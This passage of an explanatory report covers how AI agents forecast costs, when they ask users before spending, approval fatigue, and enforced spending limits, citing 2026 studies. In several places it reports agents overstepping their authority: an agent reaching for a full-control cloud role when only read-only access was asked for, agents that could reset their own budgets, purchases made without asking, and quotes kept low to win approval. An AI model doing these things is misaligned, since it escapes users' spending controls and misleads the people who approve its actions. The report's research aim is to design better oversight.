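Reliability is harder to supply because price lists don't include it. INTENT has the same problem, though, since its estimates of success also come from past calls. Software could log each tool's recent success rate and add it to the prompt, which takes much less work than retraining a model.

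The cost of tool calls during training depends on the tool. Ma and colleagues used 128 runs for each update of the model. If each run made five calls at one cent, 1,000 updates would cost $6,400, which a company could recover over many tasks. At a dollar per call, they would cost $640,000, and the developer would need a simulated version of the tool. Sun and colleagues avoided fees by having their agents search a stored copy of Wikipedia from 2018. Training on such a substitute doesn't expose an agent to the real service's failures, so the objection about reliability is strongest for the most expensive tools, where developers most need substitutes.

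## Deciding whether to proceed, hold back or ask

Once an agent has forecast an action's cost, it can start the task, leave it undone or ask the user first. The best choice depends on the forecast, how much trouble asking would cause and how much the task is worth to the user, which the agent usually knows only roughly.

### A rule for asking

Let C be the forecast cost and V the task's worth to the user. If the agent proceeds without asking, the user loses C − V whenever the task costs more than it is worth. If the agent holds back, the user misses a gain of V − C whenever the task was worth doing. A question prevents both mistakes, because the user knows V, but it costs an interruption q. The agent should therefore ask if

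E[max(0, C − V)] > q and E[max(0, V − C)] > q,

where E is the average over the values V might have. When a task looks worth doing, the first condition usually decides the matter. The expected loss from overspending has to exceed the cost of the interruption.

Suppose a task is worth $100 to the user with probability 0.8 and $10 with probability 0.2. Interrupting the user takes two minutes, which costs $2 if their time is worth $60 an hour.

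| Forecast | Expected loss if the agent proceeds | Expected gain missed if it holds back | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| $12 | $0.40 | $70.40 | proceed |
| $40 | $6.00 | $48.00 | ask |
| $90 | $16.00 | $8.00 | ask |
| $99 | $17.80 | $0.80 | hold back |

Here the rule comes down to two thresholds. The agent proceeds below $20, asks between $20 and $97.50, and holds back above that.

Wang, Liu and Wang (2026) note in *When Should AI Agents Ask?* that Eric Horvitz argued for this kind of reasoning in 1999. They study a person who oversees several agents, where the cost of a question varies because answering one agent delays the others. An agent with other work to do can benefit from asking early and working while it waits, and it can withdraw the question if it finds the answer itself. In simulations with three or four tasks, coordinating the agents' questions cut total costs by 18 to 31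 percent compared with three standard rules. Waiting can also cost money, because the cache may expire before the user replies.

### How a low forecast removes the question

Suppose the task in the example will cost $36, but the agent forecasts $12. It proceeds without asking, at an expected loss of 0.2 × $26 = $5.20, when asking would have cost $2.

If every forecast is a third of the true cost, the agent starts asking at a true cost of $60 instead of $20. Between those two costs, it doesn't ask the user, even though the expected loss rises from $2 to $10. If forecasts stay in a narrow range whatever the true cost, as they did in the tests by Bai and colleagues, the agent may be least likely to ask about the most expensive tasks.

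When a task will cost more than $60, the agent does ask, but it quotes too low a price. If a task will cost $120 and the agent quotes $40, a user who values it at $100 will approve it and lose $20. Training that rewards the agent for getting tasks approved could make low quotes more common.

Overestimates also do harm. An agent that forecasts three times the true cost would estimate the $36 task at $108 and hold back, even though the task is, on average, worth $46 more than it costs. This mistake is easier to repair, because the user can see that the work hasn't been done and tell the agent to go ahead.

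### Using an upper bound

One remedy is to apply the rule to a cautious upper bound on the cost instead of the average. The agent's own upper bound is unreliable because the true cost falls outside agents' intervals far more often than it should. Software can calculate a better one from past runs. If nine out of ten past runs cost at most four times their forecast, a $12 forecast has an upper bound of $48, and the agent asks before acting.

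The drawback is that the agent asks more questions, because any forecast above $5 now triggers one. The agent should use the bound only to decide whether to ask. If it used the bound to decide when to hold back, it would refuse any task with a forecast above about $24.

A spending limit helps in some cases where neither an average nor an upper bound is enough. Suppose a run costs $2 nineteen times out of twenty and $202 the other time, an average of $12. Asking the user at the start helps little, because the user doesn't know which kind of run it will be either. A user who values the result at $100 would sensibly approve, but would occasionally spend $102 more than the result is worth. It would work better for the user to approve spending up to $20, after which the agent has to stop and ask.

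### Approval in stages

An agent can also split the work so that a cheap first stage reveals the cost of the rest. Suppose a task is equally likely to cost $12 or $60, and the agent can find out which by doing the first $4 of work. It should finish if $8 remains, since even a user who values the result at $10 would want that, and ask if $56 remains.

In this example, the user gains $46.00 on average if the agent never asks, $49.20 if it asks at the start and $49.60 if it works in stages. The staged agent also interrupts the user only half the time. Its advantage over asking at the start is small when the initial forecast is right, but the user still gains $49.60 on average if the staged agent wrongly expected at first that the task would cost $12.

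More stages mean more interruptions, so the checks need to be in the right places. In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2026) studied where to place checks for mistakes rather than spending. They first watched eight people use three existing agents, and seven disliked that they could check only the final result. When that result was wrong, people usually searched the record from the beginning for the first mistake, corrected it and waited while the agent redid everything after it.

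The researchers modeled this process using the time a user needs to check the work and to inspect each step, the time the agent needs to redo a step, and the probability that each step is right. The model works backwards from the end of the task to find the checkpoints that minimize the expected total time.

They then tested the model on 48 people from a university community, using simulated agents that shopped online, edited images and played a cooking game. Each person did each kind of task once with checks at the points the model chose and once with a single check at the end. The extra checks cut the average time by 13.5 percent, from 265 to 229 seconds, and 39 of the 48 people preferred them. They cut the time by about 29 percent when the mistake came early, but increased it by 4.5 percent when the mistake came late.

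The time saved in ordinary use would probably be smaller, because every pair of trials in the comparison contained a planted mistake. The accuracies that Zhou and colleagues assumed imply that about a third of runs would have no mistakes, and in those runs the extra checks could only add time. The model also leaves out money. When a mistake would waste an expensive step, a check just before that step is worth more than the time it saves.

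### When users stop reading

Asking for approval protects the user only if they read the request. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes "approval fatigue", in which people who see many permission prompts stop paying attention to what they are approving.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97 percent of permission prompts. It also describes an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers worked on coding tasks and the software at one point replaced a prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6 percent of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 percent early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts.

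Anthropic published these figures to justify replacing most prompts with an automated check, which blocked 89 percent of the same commands. The testers had less reason to be careful because they were not working on their own projects, and the prompts were about danger rather than cost. Such a low refusal rate could still have a large effect on the rule for asking. If a user who should refuse does so with probability r, asking prevents only r times the expected loss. At r = 0.136, asking about the $40 forecast costs $2 and prevents an expected loss of $0.82. The agent should then ask only when the expected loss is above about $15, or above $40 if r falls to 0.05.

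Users seem to read plans more carefully than individual permission prompts. They rejected 39 percent of the plans Claude presented but only 3 percent of the prompts. People reject plans for many reasons besides cost, but the difference suggests that an agent should ask once about a plan and its total price instead of asking about each purchase.

Evidence also suggests that agents can get most of the benefit of many questions by asking only a few. In *Ask Less, Ask Better*, Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues (2026) tested eight models on customer-service tasks with simulated users who revealed their preferences only when asked. They measured the burden on the user with a score that rises with each question, and rises more if the question is hard to read or unnecessary. Limiting agents to between one and three questions cut this burden by 36 to 73 percent and preserved 86 to 94 percent of the task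 reward. These agents asked about preferences, but questions about cost would also take up the user's attention.

### Whether agents ask unprompted

*Preference Is Not Permission* (Shimizu, HtaungKham and Fan, 2026) comes closest to testing whether agents ask before they spend. Sixteen models, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash, shopped for users who had stated a maximum price, with instructions that the user did not want unnecessary questions. When the user's request was neutral or permissive, the models bought an otherwise suitable item 91 to 99 percent of the time, whether it cost 12 or 90 percent of the maximum. At 120 percent, they almost never bought it. The models treated the maximum as permission to spend anything below it.

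Fifteen annotators, who played the shopper and chose how far the agent could go alone, were more cautious than the models. Even when the item fitted, could be returned and had a normal price, they withheld permission to buy automatically in 37 of 63 judgments, mostly because they wanted the agent to ask first. Across all cases, the annotators wanted a question half the time, while the models asked 4 percent of the time. Giving the models a short list of rules based on each annotator's choices raised that rate to 32 percent and cut unauthorized purchases by 35 percentage points on average. However, the models then missed 36 percent of the purchases that the annotator would have allowed, up from 15 percent.

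The annotators often disagreed with one another, so no single threshold would suit everyone. But a simple statistical model given 30 to 40 of a person's choices about automatic purchases typically predicted that person's other choices with 79 percent accuracy. A company could use a similar record of approvals and refusals to estimate the price at which each user wants the agent to ask first.

Asking a model whether it would check with the user is a poor way to predict whether it will. *DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) gave ten models the same 48 situations twice, first as proposed actions to judge and then as tasks to carry out with tools. All ten asked less often when they acted. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite's rate of asking fell from 47.5 to 4.2 percent. The two versions differed in several ways, so the cause of the drop is unclear. The three models tested with a written policy on when to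 ask followed it with 97 to 100 percent accuracy.

Agents that ask the user seem to overstep less often. In *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (2026), agents exceeded their authority in 14.0 percent of runs where they consulted the user before finishing, and in 21.6 percent of runs where they did not. This is a correlation, and the agents that asked may have been more careful in general.

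Leaving the arithmetic to the model is risky. In *Act or Escalate?*, DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026) studied a closely related rule, in which an agent hands a decision to a person if the expected cost of a mistake exceeds the cost of the person's time. If a mistake costs four times as much as asking, the agent should ask whenever its chance of being right is below 75 percent. For each decision, they gave eight models a hint and stated its accuracy. When the models weren't told the costs, some usually acted alone at a stated accuracy of 55 percent, while others usually asked even above 90 percent.

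Telling Qwen3.5-9B the ratio of costs raised its share of correct choices only from 62 to 64 percent, but also letting it reason raised the share to 79 percent. Training it on worked calculations raised the share to nearly 100 percent, even on a kind of decision it hadn't seen in training. That success depended on having the accuracy in the prompt, and an agent that forecasts its own costs has no such reliable number. The researchers also prove that a consistently high or low estimate raises the expected cost.

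No published test appears to cover both forecasting what a task will cost and then deciding whether to ask. On the evidence above, the safest design is an explicit threshold, such as "ask before committing more than $20", with ordinary software comparing the estimate to the threshold.

### What a request should contain

The user has to be able to decide from the request alone. That takes a range instead of a single figure, the main reason the cost is uncertain, and a cheaper option if there is one. The DN42 agent, which never asked before renting its machines, could have written:

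> I want to rent five large servers to scan DN42. They cost $240 to $360 a day until we stop them, and I don't know when the administrators will let us join. A $5-a-month server could scan just the addresses in use. Should I rent the large servers for one day (at most $360), rent the small one, or wait?

The user can see from the range and the daily rate how the bill will grow. If the agent states what it is uncertain about, the user may be able to resolve it, for instance by contacting the administrators. With a cheaper option, the user doesn't have to choose between overspending and getting nothing.

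Zhang and colleagues similarly rate a question as valuable if the answer is missing from the conversation, the agent can't look it up, the task depends on it and the user can supply it. By that standard, an agent should look up the price of a server itself and ask the user only whether the result is worth the money. It should also keep the message short and avoid jargon.

When an agent offers several options, the reply has to pick one. Pochampally answered the agents' questions with a fixed approval. The agents then carried out the action 97.5 percent of the time if they had simply asked for permission, but only 65 percent of the time if their question had offered an alternative. A button for each option would make it clear which one the user chose.

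Approval can also go out of date. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a hypothetical company that authorizes an agent to spend $20,000 on servers, then lowers the limit to $10,000 while the agent is negotiating. The agent checked its authority only at the start, so it closes the deal above the new limit. A second check just before payment would have revealed the lower limit. For the same reason, an approval should cover one action up to a stated sum, and the agent should ask again if the forecast rises above it.

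### Limits as a second safeguard

Forecasts can be too low and users can approve without reading, so an agent also needs limits that hold even when both happen. Some features look like limits but are only guidance. Anthropic's *Task budgets* describes one, still in beta in November 2026, that shows the model a countdown of the tokens left for its current task. The minimum budget is 20,000 tokens. Claude can exceed the budget to finish an action, and the only enforced limit in this setup is a separate cap on the length of each reply.

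The countdown doesn't track the bill closely either, because it counts each token once, no matter how often the model processes it. In the first section's example, a twenty-call run would use about 80,000 tokens of its task budget, while the provider would bill for 960,000 input tokens. Going from 20 to 100 calls would use five times as much of the budget but cost nearly nine times as much money.

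Anthropic recommends first running typical tasks without a budget, then setting the initial budget at the 99th percentile of what those tasks used. The June 2026 version of its *Task budgets* also warns that a model may refuse a task, reduce its scope or stop early if the budget is far too small.

Anthropic's hosted agents can have an enforced spending cap. In a demonstration in *Budgets* (Avilla, 2026), an agent researching a market had a cap of 10 cents and stopped after the call that took its spending to 12 cents. The session kept its files and history, so when Avilla raised the cap to $5, the agent continued from the same point and finished at $1.83. The cap includes spending by any helper agents but, like the dollar cap in the first section, counts only the cost of model tokens.

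An alert is weaker than either, because it only reports spending. If an agent spends s dollars an hour and billing data arrives D hours late, an alert set at A dollars reaches the user after about

A + sD

dollars. At Jenkins's rate of about $20 an hour, a $50 alert with a 24-hour delay would arrive at $530. At the DN42 agent's rate, it would arrive only after almost the whole bill.

An agent must also be unable to change or reset its own limit. In one case at Anthropic, an agent that was supposed to set up read-only access to billing tried to use a role with full control of the cloud account. An automated check blocked it, but with that role the agent could presumably have changed the account's spending controls. Docker keeps the counters for its agent budgets in memory, so they reset when the server restarts, and an agent able to restart the server could use its full budget again.

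Limits on single payments would not stop a retry loop like the accounting agent's because they don't track the running total, as *SoK* (2026) notes in its review of payments by agents. A monthly cap for a whole organization, such as the one described in Anthropic's *Set a spend limit*, covers many sessions, but one agent could use it all up.

### Whether limits make forecasts unnecessary

There is a good case for relying on limits alone. Limits work even when the forecast is bad, they need no training data, and agents mostly respect them when users state them plainly. *Agent Money Benchmark* (Chen, Hsieh and Fu, 2026) gave 12 models money to buy data from simulated sellers, and the models passed 304 of 324 tests of buying within a budget. If the software pauses a run at the limit instead of ending it, the user can pay to continue without losing the work.

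The next table compares the options for the task in the earlier example, which is worth either $100 or $10. One column is for a cost to finish of $36 and the other is for $500.

| Arrangement | Average result if the task costs $36 | Average result if the task costs $500 |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast of $12, no limit | +$46.00 | −$418 |
| Correct forecast, no limit | +$49.20 | $0 |
| No forecast, limit equal to the task's worth | +$49.20 | −$82 |
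| No forecast, limit of $20, then a question | +$45.20 | −$22 |

On the $36 task, a limit equal to the task's worth leaves the user as well off as a correct forecast would. On the $500 task, either limit prevents most of the loss that the bad forecast would allow. If forecasts are often this wrong, it makes more sense to work on limits than on forecasts.

But both limits lose money on the $500 task, because the agent spends up to the limit before anyone learns that it can't finish. A correct forecast avoids the expense. The third arrangement also requires the user to put a price on every task in advance, which takes attention. The fourth assumes that the user chooses correctly at the pause, which requires some idea of what the rest will cost. In Avilla's demonstration, the agent had spent 12 cents and written nothing when it paused. It went on to spend 15 times as much, which the user could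 not have guessed at that point.

A limit also doesn't stop an agent from wasting money within it. In tests by Chen, Hsieh and Fu, who work for a company that runs a payment and model service, sellers sometimes asked for a second payment for data the agent already had. The agents paid in 52 of 108 cases. Claude Opus 5.5 refused all nine requests it received, while Claude Sonnet 5.5 paid all nine and still passed every budget test. The budgets covered only data. In a separate set of research tasks, Claude Fable 5.2 spent less than a cent per question on data and $2.20 on its own tokens.

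Using forecasts with a limit can save more than the limit alone, as TokenCast's forecasts did in the replayed coding runs. A single procedure can combine the two. The agent asks the user to approve a forecast range, and the software enforces the top of that range as a limit. If the run reaches the limit, the software pauses the work and shows the user a new forecast for the remainder, which can draw on the record of the work so far.
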